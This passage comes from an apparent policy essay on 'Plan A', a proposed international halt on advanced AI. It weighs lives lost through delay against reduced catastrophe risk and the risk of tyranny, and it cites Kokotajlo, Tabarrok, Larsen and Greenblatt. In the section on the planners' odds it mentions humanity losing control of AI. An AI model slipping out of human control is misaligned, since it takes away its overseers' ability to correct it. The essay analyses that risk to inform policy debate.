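Scher and colleagues list lost benefits among the downsides of their agreement but don't estimate their size. An extreme case gives a rough ceiling on the lives at stake. About 60 million people die each year, or 0.75 percent of the world's population. If superintelligence would have ended all death immediately, a ten-year delay would lead to the deaths of about 7.5 percent of the people alive today. For someone who cares only about people alive today, c would be 7.5 points, and a regime with a = 7 would fail even with no risk of tyranny.

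No technology would save everyone at once, so the real figure would be much lower. It would be lower still for anyone who cares about future generations, because extinction would destroy far more than the lives of people alive today. A permanent halt is different because later generations would also lose the benefits.

The loss depends on what the halt allows. The draft agreement would keep existing AI and specialised systems. According to the summary by 80,000 Hours, Kokotajlo expects that even AI frozen at today's level would, over the next 20 years, change the world as much as the internet did. Plan A would allow much more progress, with AI as capable as top human experts by the mid-2030s and economic output roughly doubling every year. Those growth forecasts may be far too optimistic, but a plan that permits so much progress gives up less than an immediate freeze.

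Maxwell Tabarrok, another critic of Plan A, adds that safety has advanced alongside capability. He asks what researchers could have learned during a pause in 2023 about making a 2026 model such as Anthropic's Mythos safe. If he is right, an early halt would also have a smaller *a*, because researchers would lack the systems they most need to study. Thomas Larsen, who worked on the plan, answered that it would pause only after AI had reached the level of top experts. That answer doesn't apply to an indefinite halt at today's level, although researchers could still learn a great deal from existing models.

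### The planners' own odds

The AI Futures Project calls Plan A "the least bad plan we currently know of". According to the 80,000 Hours summary, the project gives a 5 to 20 percent chance that governments will adopt the plan or something like it, somewhat above the 3 to 15 percent that Friedman reported. Kokotajlo has since revised his own estimate, according to the legal site Lawfare.

Even if governments adopt the plan, Kokotajlo sees roughly a 15 percent chance of total catastrophe, which he compares to "playing Russian roulette with everyone". He also thinks people are more likely than not to lose control of AI under current conditions. If most such losses would be catastrophic, his figures imply that the plan would cut the risk of catastrophe by around 35 percentage points or more. Even if he regarded lasting tyranny as twice as bad as extinction, he could then favour the plan as long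 as it raised the chance of tyranny by less than about 17 points.

The low odds of adoption do not affect whether the plan would be worth having, because an unadopted plan neither prevents catastrophe nor creates tyranny. They do matter to people deciding whether to campaign for it, since the campaign might produce a worse version. Suppose the full plan has a = 30 and b = 5, a stripped-down version has a = 2 and b = 7, and w = 1. The full plan would be a gain of 25 points and the stripped-down version a loss of 5, so campaigning would do more harm than good if the stripped-down version were more than five times as likely to result as the full plan.

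Greenblatt, who supports Plan A, thinks partial versions would still be useful and that governments could improve them later, as long as they kept verification and very strong transparency. The version Alexander fears would keep the ban on open models but drop the duty to publish research, so it would lack much of the transparency that Greenblatt's optimism depends on.
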